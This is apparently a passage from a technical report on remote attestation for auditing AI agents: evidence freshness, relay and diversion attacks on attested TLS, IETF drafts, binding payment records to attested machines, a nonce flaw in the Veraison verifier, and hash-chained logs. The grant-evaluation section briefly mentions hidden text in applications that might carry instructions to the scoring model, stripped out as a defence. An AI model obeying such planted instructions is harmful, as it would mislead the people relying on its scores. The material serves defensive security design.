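A nonce is one of three common ways to show that evidence is recent. Birkholz and colleagues also describe timestamps and epoch identifiers.

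With a timestamp, the machine puts the current time in the evidence before signing it. The verifier then checks that

**time of appraisal − time of signing < permitted age**

The permitted age must allow for differences between the two clocks. This method needs no challenge, so a machine can produce evidence at any time and send it later. But the method relies on a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs can get the time only from outside. If the payment agent's machine takes its time from a host that the audited company controls, the company can produce evidence today and give it next Tuesday's date.

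A nonce avoids this problem because only the challenger needs a clock. The evidence must be younger than the nonce it contains, so the verifier can work out the evidence's maximum age from the time the challenger sent the nonce. But the challenger has to send a new nonce for every piece of evidence and remember it until the answer arrives.

An epoch identifier resembles a nonce that many machines share. A distributor sends a new identifier to the machines and the verifier at intervals, say every ten minutes, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. The verifier compares it with the latest identifier it has received. It usually accepts the previous one for a short while too, because a new identifier may reach different machines at different times. The verifier only has to remember a few identifiers, even if thousands of agents send it evidence.

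| Method | Who needs a reliable clock | Main cost | How an attacker might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The attester and the verifier | Keeping the clocks right | Setting the attester's clock wrong |
| Nonce | The challenger | An extra exchange of messages each time | Predicting or reusing a nonce |
| Epoch identifier | The distributor | Running the distributor | Delaying or withholding new identifiers |

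Someone who can delay messages to the verifier can keep it in an old epoch, so that it accepts evidence from before a machine was compromised. Signing and numbering epoch identifiers exposes forged, missing or reordered ones but doesn't stop delays, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. Even if no messages are delayed, a company could produce evidence at the start of an epoch, replace the runtime, and keep using that evidence for the rest of the ten minutes.

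Months later, the auditor needs to work out when the machine signed the evidence, and a nonce doesn't help unless someone knows when the service created it. If the payment service recorded that time, the machine must have signed the evidence after it. If the verifier also put a time in its signed result, the machine must have signed before then. Together, the two times show the period in which the machine signed, without relying on the company's clock.

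### From measurement to payment

All three methods date the signing of the evidence, which may come long after the measurement. In the payment case, the times might be as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March, 09:00:00 | AMD's processor measures the guest and starts it |
| 20 March, 14:00:00 | The payment service sends a nonce |
| 20 March, 14:00:02 | The processor signs the report |
| 20 March, 14:00:04 | The verifier issues its result |
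| 20 March, 14:09:00 | The service makes the payment over the same connection |

The nonce shows that the report is at most four seconds old when the verifier issues its result. The measurement in it is 77 hours old. Birkholz and colleagues suggest a way for a verifier to take account of this if the evidence also includes the time between measurement and signing:

**age of measurement ≤ (appraisal − sending of nonce) + (signing − measurement)**

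The verifier can measure the first part, four seconds, with its own clock. The second part, 77 hours, comes from the attester. SEV-SNP reports do not include the launch time, so software in the guest would have to supply it, and an attacker might have taken over that software since the launch.

A verifier can make a cruder check using the report identifier, which stays the same until the guest stops. It can record when it first sees each identifier and require a restart after a day. Restarting reloads the measured files, which removes an attacker who has changed only the runtime's memory. The attacker may be able to get back in the same way, however.

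Another nine minutes pass between the verdict and the payment. The payment service can shorten this gap by setting an earlier expiry time or by requesting new evidence just before a large payment. It cannot eliminate the gap, because the machine may change right after it signs the evidence, and the verifier's policy may change right after the verifier signs the verdict.

### Tying evidence to a connection

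An attacker can also send an instruction from one machine with fresh evidence from another, approved machine, which is called a relay attack. Suppose the company runs the approved guest on one server and a doctored agent on another. The doctored agent gets the nonce from the payment service and passes it to the approved guest. It then forwards the guest's report with its own payment instruction. Every step of the appraisal succeeds because the report is genuine.

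The usual defence starts with a key that software in the TEE creates after launch. The private key stays in protected memory. The hash of the public key goes into the report data, together with the nonce:

**report data = Hash(public key || nonce)**

The payment service checks that the program at the other end of the connection can sign with the matching private key. The doctored agent cannot, and if it uses its own key instead, the hash is wrong. The approved runtime must also refuse to sign messages for other programs, or the doctored agent could send it whatever needed a signature.

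Most of the research applies this idea to TLS, with the server as the machine that undergoes attestation and a client that wants to send it secret data. In simplified form, a TLS 1.3 connection starts like this:

1. The client picks a random secret *x* and sends a public value derived from it, written gˣ.
2. The server picks its own secret *y* and sends gʸ. Each side can now calculate the shared secret gˣʸ, but somebody who sees only the two public values cannot.
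3. The server sends its certificate.
4. The server signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key. Each side then sends a message confirming that it has the same keys and saw the same messages.
5. The two sides exchange data, encrypted with keys derived from the shared secret.

Attested TLS designs differ in when they send the evidence. Intra-handshake designs send it with the certificate in the third step of the handshake, and post-handshake designs send it after the fourth step is complete.

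### Diversion to another machine

Some designs replace the certificate with the evidence. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed two of these, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a, and found that an attacker can divert the client to a different server. The evidence shows that the server is an approved kind of machine, but without a certificate the client cannot check whose machine it is.

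The same confusion could affect the payment service. If the runtime is public, anybody can start version 2.5 on a rented AMD server and pass the appraisal. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Sound evidence therefore has to come with an ordinary proof of identity.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding a proof of which organisation the machine belongs to. It treats diversion as a threat only if the attacker can send the client to a machine open to physical attack, so a client could accept only machines in a trusted organisation's data centre. For the payment agent, the auditor could use this proof to check whether the machine was at a cloud provider or in the audited company's own building.

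### Relay attacks with a stolen key

A relay becomes possible again if the attacker obtains the private key that the evidence vouches for. The attack then works as follows:

1. The client connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be the genuine server, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker opens a second connection to the genuine server, passes on the nonce and receives fresh evidence for the stolen key.
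3. The attacker picks its own secret *y*, signs the handshake with the stolen key and forwards the evidence.
4. The client finds everything in order and sends its data. The attacker reads the data, passes it to the genuine server and returns the genuine answer.

The client notices nothing because it gets the answer it expected. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay, and set out what an attacker needs for it. In their notation, T is the ability to pass as the service, such as possession of its certificate key. B is possession of the secret that the evidence vouches for, and R₀ is ordinary hardware. One sufficient combination is

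**T and R₀ and B → successful relay**

Many designs use a single long-lived key as both the certificate key and the key in the evidence. Anyone who steals it has both T and B, and can carry out the attack from any computer. With separate keys, the attacker has to steal two secrets.

There is another route that needs no copy of the secret in the evidence:

**T and R → successful relay**

Here R is access to a running TEE that the client's policy accepts, under conditions that let the attacker read the data the TEE receives. Tying the evidence more tightly to the connection does not block this attack, because the attacker's own TEE can produce suitable evidence. A policy that accepts only particular machines makes the attack harder.

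A TLS key can leak even if no one breaks into the TEE. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that software in the guest usually creates the key, and may use poor random numbers to do so. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Copies of a virtual machine could also generate the same key. The attestation report would still look valid, because AMD's firmware copies the report data without checking where the key came from.

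### What the formal analysis found

Sardar and colleagues modelled intra-handshake attestation in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol. They tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection, using the client's random values, the server's public key, an early value from the TLS key calculation, and combinations of these. The model allowed for a leaked TLS key, and none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

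Their explanation is that the evidence has to include something that depends on a secret shared by the two ends of this particular connection. In slides for an IETF meeting, Sardar (2026), in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat*, distinguishes three levels of increasing strength:

| What the evidence depends on | Messages that enter into it |
|---|---|
| The shared secret gˣʸ | The two public values |
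| The key for the client's handshake messages | The complete opening messages from both sides |
| The key for the client's application data | Everything up to the server's final handshake message |

Only post-handshake evidence can include the key that encrypts the requests. Intra-handshake evidence is sent with the certificate, before the server has sent its final handshake message, so that key does not exist yet when the hardware signs the evidence.

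The flaw affected working products. Sardar and colleagues told the first vendor in October 2025. The resulting entry in the public vulnerability database, CVE-2026-33697, appeared in March 2026 and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. The software company Privasys abandoned intra-handshake attestation in two of its libraries in September. That same month, the researchers still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which the company uses for WhatsApp.

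These results concern attested servers, and Sardar and colleagues make no claims about attested clients such as the payment agent. The agent's auditor would also worry less about stolen data than about an altered program sending instructions over a connection that appears to lead to the approved machine. The reasoning about shared secrets seems to apply there too, but the published proofs do not cover this case.

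### The IETF's work on attested TLS

The IETF has a working group for this problem, SEAT. Its charter, on the IETF page *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard way to tie evidence to a TLS 1.3 connection, with fresh evidence for each connection. The group may add extensions to TLS but may not change its existing messages or key calculation. The group is also supposed to have researchers formally analyse the protocol while it writes the specification.

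Engineers disagree about the timing of the evidence. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, favour sending it during the handshake. Applications then need no changes, and each side knows about the other's identity and software before any data flows. Their July revision ties the evidence to the connection with a value calculated, in simplified form, as

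**binder = Hash(opening messages from both sides || server's public key)**

They also require an ordinary certificate, which addresses diversion. They expect the binder to stop relays, assuming the TEE generates the TLS key, never releases it, and checks the binder against it.

Sardar and colleagues reject this because everything in the formula is public. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a protocol may assume that the key never leaks. An auditor has reason to be cautious about that assumption, because a company that wants to deceive the auditor might leak its own key. The formula is not among the seven that Sardar and colleagues list as tested, and Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs formal validation.

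When attestation happens after the handshake, the connection works before the evidence arrives, so software must hold back its data until the appraisal succeeds. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which does this without changes to the application. Evidence from the server's TEE covers the public value gʸ for that connection, and a gate on the client's machine blocks outgoing data until the evidence passes. A stolen certificate key is then not enough for an attacker, who would also need the server's secret for that connection.

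In tests on a server with confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, it handled small requests in 57% to 66% less time than a gateway that runs one TLS connection inside another.

A payment agent might keep a connection open for days, and a connection that long needs new evidence from time to time. TLS lets a server ask a client to authenticate again, and Sheffer and colleagues would use this to carry fresh evidence from the client. TLS has no equivalent way for a client to make this request of a server, so one option they consider is to close the connection and start a new one.

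The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* document list, whose newest entry dates from 20 September 2026, shows that the group had adopted only a document on use cases and that the competing protocols were still individual drafts.

### Context diversion

An approved machine at the right end of a secure connection may still be using its authority for the wrong purpose. For example, if the company runs a payment agent and a payroll agent in the same guest, the payroll agent could present the payment agent's mandate over a connection that the evidence fully covers. The mandate would be authentic, the machine approved and the connection secure, but the mandate would belong to a different agent from the one presenting it.

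In *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, Okutomi (2026) calls this failure "context diversion". The individual draft lists eight matters on which everything presented must agree. Okutomi uses "verifier" to mean the party that decides whether to accept the agent, here the payment service.

| What has to agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The live connection and its endpoint | Somebody is relaying messages between the agent and the service |
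| The attested platform, if the service requires attestation | The evidence is stale or forged |
| The tie between the evidence, the authority and the connection | The agent borrows another machine's evidence |
| Service, customer or deployment | An agent from the test system reaches the live one |
| The acting agent | The payroll agent uses the payment agent's mandate |
| The task | A mandate for the March invoice supports a payment in April |
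| The target or operation | Permission to read a balance supports a transfer |
| The permissions in force | The agent gets wider powers than its user granted |

Appraising the evidence covers only the platform and part of the tie to the connection. For the last five rows, the payment service must know in advance what to expect. Okutomi insists that these expectations come from the service's own policy and trusted sources, never from the agent's description of itself. If the agent's message contains "task: March invoice" and the service uses those words to decide which task to check for, the check will always succeed.

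A program that creates another agent may keep a copy of that agent's private key, so a signature made with that key does not show which of them acted. Where this distinction matters, Okutomi recommends evidence that the creator cannot access the key.

An acceptance applies to one connection, and the agent must establish its position again after reconnecting. Okutomi also requires the service's internal record of the decision to list what it does not prove, including that the action was correct, that it succeeded, and that the audit record is complete.

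### Who runs the verifier

The payment service can run its own verifier or rely on one from a cloud provider, a chip maker or an independent firm. The choice affects the quality of the appraisal and what the auditor can conclude from it.

| Who runs it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service | It needs no outside party's verdict | It has to keep up with every platform's formats, flaws and reference values |
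| The cloud provider | It knows its own machines and firmware | It judges machines that it hosts itself |
| The chip maker | It learns of flaws in its firmware early, and everyone already relies on its keys | It decides how severely to judge its own products |
| An independent firm | It need not have a stake in the hardware or the payment | It needs up-to-date information from all the others, and sees confidential evidence |

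A cloud provider's verifier may be adequate for the payment audit because the provider, like Amazon when it signs a Nitro Enclave's attestation, has no stake in the payment. A payment service that runs its own verifier can rely on the verdict, but the service is a party to any dispute over who caused a wrong payment, so the auditor may want a second opinion. The auditor can get one if somebody kept the original evidence as well as the verdict.

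The payment service must also know which verifier it is dealing with. Voit and colleagues distinguish between the organisation that develops a verifier and the particular software build. The build would matter to an auditor who learned that one release skipped the revocation check. In the scheme by Sheffer and colleagues, each side can state at the start of a connection which verifiers' results it accepts.

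A single verifier may not be able to interpret all of a machine's evidence. The payment agent's evidence could include a report from AMD's processor, another from an NVIDIA GPU, and hashes of the model and prompt template that only an audit firm can recognise. A verifier that can interpret only the AMD report would have to mark the other parts as unknown. Voit and colleagues likewise expect that a relying party may trust a given verifier for only one type of hardware, and need several verifiers to cover all of it.

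An IETF draft on attestation with multiple verifiers describes ways to divide the appraisal among them. In a hierarchy, a lead verifier splits the evidence, sends each part to a specialist verifier and combines the results into one. In a cascade, each verifier appraises the parts it can and passes the evidence and the partial results to the next. Either way, the payment service receives one result and needs to trust only the verifier that signed it. However, that verifier has to authenticate the others' results and decide which verifier's result to accept for each part.

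The verifier that combines the results also has to check that the GPU's report is bound to the processor's, because a specialist verifier that receives only one of the two reports cannot check this.

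## How a record of an action is tied to an attested machine

An attestation result describes a machine, but the auditor of the payment agent has to judge a log entry. The company can supply a valid result and a valid entry that have no connection to each other. As in a relay attack, it could obtain a genuine report from the approved guest while a doctored runtime on a second server makes the payments and writes the log. The report would pass every step of the appraisal and the log entry would have a valid signature, so the auditor could not tell from the two documents which machine wrote the entry.

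Packing both into one file doesn't connect them either, because the RFC 9999 wrapper for attestation messages adds no signature. As Sokolov points out in the draft on action records, the standard therefore requires a cryptographic link between pieces of evidence that are sent together as coming from one machine. A shared nonce is too weak a link, since the company can pass it to both servers, as it could with the GPU reports.

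### Hashes in each direction

The simplest way to tie a record to an attested machine is to include a hash of the attestation evidence in the record. If the record's signature covers that hash, nobody can later replace the evidence with a report from a day when the machine was in a better state. But an administrator with a copy of the record-signing key can write a new record that cites any genuine report.

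A link in the opposite direction puts a hash of the record inside the evidence. On the agent's AMD machine, software in the guest can write the hash into the report data. A TPM has an equivalent field, the qualifying data, which it signs together with its registers. If somebody then changes the amount in the record, its hash no longer matches the one the hardware signed. The technique is older than AI agents. Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE, has a field in its reports for the same purpose, as Sokolov (2026) notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the technique to each answer an agent gives.

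However, the hardware signs whatever hash the software submits, so a company that has edited a record can request a new report covering the edited version. The original nonce does not prevent this, because by then the company knows it and can supply it again. The auditor needs something that dates the first report, such as a verifier's signed and timestamped result.

A record and an attestation report cannot each contain the other's hash, because whichever was created first would need a hash that did not exist yet. To link them in both directions, the software can finish the record, obtain a report that covers it, and then sign a short statement containing the hashes of both.

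### Keys that only approved software can use

Neither hash shows which software wrote the record. To show that, the key that signs the records has to belong to the measured environment. The guest can create a key after launch, tie it to its report data, as it does to protect a connection, and sign records with it. One report then covers every record that the key signs, which takes much less work than producing a new report for each payment. If the guest never stores the private key, the key disappears when the guest stops, and the company cannot use it months later to rewrite the log.

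Other hardware can also hold the key. In *Aegon* (2026), Android phones sign receipts for the web content that an AI agent reads. The key is in StrongBox, a separate security chip that never exports it, and a certificate chain shows that the hardware generated it. *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format in which a cryptographic module can describe itself and its keys. Such evidence establishes where a key is but doesn't necessarily identify the software requesting signatures, and a tampered-with runtime may be able to obtain them as easily as an approved one.

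A TPM can narrow this gap by sealing a key, which means unlocking it only while chosen registers hold specified values. In the earlier toy example, an approved machine finished starting up with 94 in its register, and the machine with the doctored kernel with 15. A key sealed to 94 would stay locked on the second machine.

A company with many machines may prefer one signing key for all of them. Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms*, describe a key service that releases keys only to attested machines:

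1. The machine asks the key service for a key, and a session identifier marks the request.
2. The machine sends the verifier its evidence, a public key of its own, the session identifier and a nonce.
3. The verifier signs a result that names the machine and repeats the other values.
4. The key service checks the result against its policy and encrypts the requested key with the machine's public key.

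Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the delivery, so an attacker can't divert it to an unapproved machine. The session identifier prevents the machine from using a result from one request to support another request. In a variant, the service keeps the signing key and signs data on the machine's behalf.

In both versions, whoever controls the key service can sign records without any agent being involved. In one scenario that Xia and colleagues describe, an enterprise runs its own key service for workloads in a public cloud. This protects the enterprise's data from the cloud provider, but it would work poorly for auditing the enterprise.

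| Link | Substitution it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The record contains a hash of the evidence | Replacing the evidence behind a record | Somebody with the signing key writes a new record that cites genuine evidence |
| The evidence covers a hash of the record | Changing the record and keeping the evidence | The company obtains new evidence for the changed record |
| The measured guest creates the signing key | Signing a record on another computer | An attacker who takes over the guest signs false records |
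| A key service releases the key to approved machines | Signing a record on an unapproved machine | The key service's owner signs records directly |

### The payment record in full

Sokolov's draft combines several of these links in an "action evidence package". Revision 06, dated 31 August 2026, was still the latest in late November. It separates the record, which can hold a detailed account of events, from a short set of claims that identifies one action and contains hashes of the related documents. Here are the claims for an invented payment of €4,200, under a mandate that allows up to €5,000:

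| Claim | What it contains in this case | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | payment-0017 | The identifiers of earlier payments |
| Authority | Hash of the mandate for Northgate Paper, valid until 31 March | The mandate that the user approved |
| Action | Hash of the instruction to pay €4,200 for invoice 318 | The instruction that the payment service received |
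| Outcome | Hash of the service's reply, "accepted", with its reference number | The service's own copy of the reply |
| Previous record (optional) | Hash of the record for payment-0016 | That record |
| Platform evidence | Hash of the signed evidence | The evidence on file |
| Audit context (optional) | A label that links this record to related ones | The logs of approvals and delegations |

The evidence that the payment service checked at 14:00 cannot cover the outcome, because the service did not make the payment until 14:09. The machine has to produce more evidence afterwards. This order of events would create both links:

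1. The recorder hashes the mandate and the instruction as the agent submits the payment.
2. The payment service replies "accepted" and includes a new nonce.
3. The recorder hashes the reply and completes the record.
4. The attesting environment signs evidence that covers the new nonce and the hash of the record.
5. The recorder hashes this evidence, adds the result to the claims and signs them.

If the company substitutes a mandate with a higher limit, the authority hash no longer matches, and if it substitutes a "rejected" reply, the outcome hash no longer matches. The company could sign new claims, but the old evidence would still contain the hash of the original record. The payment service compares the action and outcome with what it observed itself. It also has to refuse a second use of "payment-0017", because a record can remain valid without authorising the same payment again.

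Both sides must hash exactly the same bytes. "€4,200" and "4200.00 EUR" are the same amount but have unrelated hashes, and so do two files that list the same fields in a different order. The draft requires implementers to specify the bytes but does not yet settle the encoding, so two companies could follow it and still be unable to check each other's records.

A hash may also reveal more than a company expects. There are only 500,000 amounts up to €5,000.00, so anyone who can predict the rest of the instruction could try every amount on a laptop in seconds and find the one that matches. Sokolov therefore wants implementers to decide whether to add a random value, or salt, before hashing, or to use a secret key in the calculation.

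### Why the record register has no fixed reference value

A TPM can also extend a register with each record, which preserves the order in which the records arrived. But nobody can publish a reference value for that register, because it depends on details that aren't known in advance, such as tomorrow's payment reference. By contrast, a publisher can calculate runtime 2.5's measurement weeks ahead.

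In Sokolov's draft, the verifier instead starts from an approved earlier state. The manifest lists the register's value before the machine adds any records, and the machine sends an event log with the hash of each record. The verifier replays the log from the approved value. With the earlier toy hash (the remainder after division by 97), three payments might go like this:

| Record and its hash | Register before | Joined number | Register after |
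|---|---|---|---|
| First payment, 30 | 00 | 0030 | 30 |
| Second payment, 58 | 30 | 3058 | 51 |
| Third payment, 73 | 51 | 5173 | 32 |

The TPM signs a state in which this register holds 32. If the company alters the second record so that its hash becomes 11, the replay ends at 85 instead of 32. If it deletes that record from the log, the replay ends at 66.

A TPM quote contains one combined hash of the selected registers, not their separate values. The verifier therefore hashes the replayed value together with the values the machine reports for the other selected registers, and compares the result with the signed hash. It also checks that the qualifying data matches a hash of the nonce and the latest record's hash. This second check ties the latest record to a particular challenge, which the register alone does not do.

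To check the thousandth payment since start-up, a verifier needs either the hashes of the 999 earlier records or an intermediate register value that it has already confirmed. The payment agent's AMD machine has no registers for measurements made after launch, so a virtual TPM would have to keep the register. Without a virtual TPM, the guest could request a new AMD report for each record.

### The experiment with Veraison

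Sokolov tested part of this design in June 2026 with Veraison, an open-source verifier. A full account is in Sokolov (2026), *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*. The test used swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM, on a single workstation. Three registers received stand-ins for firmware, a bootloader and a kernel, such as the hash of the phrase "kernel-v1". A fourth received the hash of the outcome of a made-up agent action. Sokolov gave Veraison the public key and the expected combined hash of the registers in advance, then submitted a quote in each of three cases:

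| Case | What Sokolov changed | Veraison's value for executable software | Overall status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Nothing | 2 (affirming) | Affirming |
| Altered outcome | The fourth register received the hash of a different outcome | 33 (warning) | Contraindicated |
| Flipped byte | One byte in the signed part of the quote | 99 (contraindicated) | Contraindicated |

Sokolov also checked the matching quote with a separate program, which confirmed the signature and the combined hash of the registers. In the second row, the overall status is the worst possible, but the value for executable software is only a mild warning. Sokolov left this inconsistency for Veraison's maintainers to explain. A payment service that looked only at the value for executable software would see just the mild warning.

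Altering the outcome was a limited test of the binding. Sokolov had the emulated TPM measure a different outcome and sign a new quote, rather than pairing an existing quote with a changed record. Veraison rejected the new quote because it already had the correct value for that record. A payment service would not have that value, and the run did not test the replay method that is supposed to replace it.

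An earlier run, described in the paper on hardware-rooted attestation, tried the missing pairing, with qualifying data that contained a hash of the action's outcome and a nonce. When Sokolov presented a forged outcome with the old quote, a standard TPM tool rejected it. The run used a minimal program in place of the verifier, and the TPM was again emulated.

By the draft's own account, much of it remains untested. It proposes six test cases, and the Veraison run covered only the platform checks in three of them. The run did not use the package's set of claims or check whether anyone had authorised the action. It bound an outcome to the evidence, but it did not bind the key that signs the records. Sokolov planned a demonstration with a physical TPM for an IETF hackathon in July, but the August draft still reports only results from emulation.

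### A nonce that nobody compared

The experiment also uncovered a flaw in the verifier, Veraison. Veraison gave each session a nonce, and the emulated TPM included it in the quote it signed, but the module that appraised the quote never checked that its nonce matched the session's. Veraison copied the nonce in its signed result from its own session rather than from the evidence, which made it look as if the check had taken place.

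A company could therefore reuse one good quote after every later change to the machine. According to the draft, Sokolov did not submit a stale quote to the unmodified module, so this conclusion comes from reading the source code.

Sokolov read the code of five Veraison modules. The modules for AMD's SEV-SNP and two Arm platforms compared the evidence with the session's nonce, but the two modules for TPM evidence did not. The AMD module compares the nonce with the report data. If a guest put a combined hash of the nonce and a record in the report data instead, the module would probably need changes before it could accept the report.

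The repair consists of one line of code that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison affirmed a quote in its original session and rejected the same quote in a new one. Sokolov reported the flaw to the project on 28 June. On 10 July, a contributor submitted a change that passes on the nonce and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy, so whoever runs the verifier still has to make sure the nonces are compared.

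### A single token for the whole record

Chip makers and software companies have begun to develop a common format for records like these. Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would host TRACE, a specification by AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the software company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1*, a developer preview, puts these items in one signed token:

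- the measurement of the runtime
- hashes of the model's weights and of the policy
- a hash of the agent's tool calls, with their number
- a verifier's verdict
- a public key

A single signature covers both the verdict and the tool calls, which prevents anyone from combining the verdict from one record with the tool calls from another. The sample does not include the hardware's signed report, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the appraisal would need to obtain it separately.

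### Attested grant evaluation

A funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications wants to keep the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their writing to the model. But an applicant who appeals wants to know that the agency applied the declared rubric to the application as submitted. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design to meet both needs but doesn't build it.

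Software outside the TEE first hashes the submitted file. It then produces a plain-text version without hidden text, metadata or invisible characters, any of which might contain instructions to the model, and hashes that too. It reports anything suspicious that it removed. Inside the TEE, the evaluation software combines the plain text with the prompt and rubric, runs the model and signs a bundle:

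**E = {hash of file, hash of plain text, hash of full model input, hash of output, measurement, attestation report, timestamp, output}**

**bundle = E || signature over E**

The TEE creates a new signing key for each session. An outside timestamping authority supplies the time. When the agency adopts the policy, it signs a list of approved hashes for the model, rubric, prompt template and runtime. It stores the list in a transparency log so that it can't change the rules unnoticed after an appeal.

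An appeal board checks the hardware's signature, compares the measurement with the list, and confirms that the timestamp predates the appeal. It also checks that the output matches its hash and that the file's hash matches the submission. The last check can be stronger than the equivalent check in the payment case, because the applicant has an independent copy of the file.

Bicakci states that the attestation report certifies the signing key, but the formula for the report contains only the measurement, a nonce and a timestamp. In a real system, the report would also need to cover the public key. Otherwise, the agency could attach a genuine report to a bundle it signed with a different key.

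The agency's software converts the original file to plain text outside the TEE. The TEE checks the plain text against a hash in the agency's log, but it never receives the original file. If the software dropped a page, the TEE would sign the hashes of both the file and the plain text without detecting the omission. To find it, the appeal board has to repeat the conversion and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the plain text.

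Repeating the evaluation may not help, because language models often generate text partly at random, so the same application can get a different score. Sokolov explains that the binding shows that a particular output belongs to a particular machine state, but does not show that the model could have produced only that output. An agency could run the model five times and submit only the bundle it liked best, and that bundle would pass every check.

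### What the recorder was given

In all of these designs, the hardware receives a short string of bytes from the recorder and cannot determine whether the string is the hash of a completed payment, a rejected payment or an invented one. Sokolov acknowledges that a physical TPM would protect the signing key better than an emulated one, but would still prove only that the hash went into the signed state.

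Binding a record to an attested machine does not reveal the error when an approved but faulty runtime logs a rejected payment as "succeeded". The record, the attestation evidence and the key all match, even though the supplier has not been paid.

The outcome is better evidence if the payment service itself reports and signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts in which the service that receives a request signs hashes of the input and output and a status such as "success" or "denied". The agent's recorder can put the hash of such a receipt in the outcome claim, and the runtime cannot forge the receipt without the service's key. The receipt shows that the payment service reported success, but the auditor still has to ask Northgate Paper or its bank whether the money arrived.

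## Who keeps the records and how missing ones are noticed

Suppose the payment agent's recorder runs in an approved guest, signs with a key that never leaves the guest, and ties every record to fresh evidence. If the company hands an auditor 40 of these records and they all pass every check, the auditor still can't tell whether the agent made a 41st payment without a record in the set.

A record may be missing because it was never written. For example, an approved runtime could write a record whenever the agent uses its payment tool, but not when the agent reaches the same payment service through a command line. The company could also delete the newest records before the audit, or run two copies of the approved guest and show one copy's records to the auditor and the other's to its insurer. A TEE protects the data inside it, but the company controls the disk and the network outside, so it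 can stop a genuine record from reaching anybody.

### What a hash chain misses

An ordinary log can build its hash chain by the same rule as a TPM register, where each new link is a hash of the previous link together with the new record's hash. In the previous section's example, the records of the three payments had the toy hashes 30, 58 and 73. The company might later want to change the second payment or hide the third.

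| What the company does | Record hashes | Links in the log | Links the auditor calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30, 58, 73 | 30, 51, 32 | 30, 51, 32 | Consistent |
| Edits the second record | 30, 11, 73 | 30, 51, 32 | 30, 04, 85 | Auditor detects the edit |
| Deletes the third record | 30, 58 | 30, 51 | 30, 51 | Consistent |
| Edits the second record and rewrites the links | 30, 11, 73 | 30, 04, 85 | 30, 04, 85 | Consistent |

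The chain exposes an edit only if the company leaves the old links in place. If the company can use the signing key, it can recalculate every link, sign the new version and keep the original to show another reader.

To detect the last two changes, the auditor needs a link that somebody outside the company saved at the time. If a bank noted the value 32 after the third payment, neither false log will match it, because the shortened one ends in 51 and the rewritten one in 85.

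A TPM register can hold the latest link in hardware, but this doesn't stop the company from leaving out later payments. A quote that the chip signed after the second payment remains genuine after the third, so months later the company can present it with a matching log of only two payments. To notice the omission, someone outside the company has to know that a later quote exists.

### Records from three sides

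In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each party to an interaction writes its own records. The user's software records what the user asked for and approved. The agent records its decisions and actions, and the service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. In the revision of 7 September 2026, an auditing service puts these records into a common form, signs them with its own key and registers them in a transparency log. The auditing service must be independent of the parties whose actions it records.

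In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents departed from the request. The first agent's log may show only that it passed on the word "cheap".

The architecture uses attestation to check whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log to check whether it existed at the claimed time. A deployment can use either, both or neither. The two mechanisms protect against different kinds of cheating. A company could promptly log a false record, which a log alone would accept, or produce an attested record and then withhold it.

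All of this is for examining what happened after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat using the records to stop an agent in the middle of a task as out of scope.

### Joining four kinds of record

The architecture defines four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction record | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | A manager approves one payment to Northgate Paper |
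| Action record | An event at the boundary where a call to a tool or service took effect | The payment service accepts an instruction |
| Delegation record | A transfer of authority, with its scope and limits | The payment agent lets a sub-agent submit the payment |
| Authorization transition record | A change in permissions, such as a grant, an extension, a revocation or an expiry | The agent, which could only read the balance, may now also pay Northgate |

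Every record has its own identifier, a trace identifier shared by the whole task, and the identifier of the event that led to it. An auditor can therefore collect the records of one task from several organisations and put them in order. For an invented version of the Northgate payment, the result might look like this:

| Time | Who wrote it | Record | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Manager's approval app | int-1: one payment to Northgate Paper approved, up to €5,000 | – |
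| 13:51 | Authorisation server | auth-1: agent may pay Northgate | int-1 |
| 13:58 | Payment agent | del-1: sub-agent may submit one payment before 14:30 | int-1 |
| 14:09 | Sub-agent | act-1: €4,200 paid | del-1 |
| 14:09 | Payment service | act-2: €4,200 accepted from sub-agent | del-1 |
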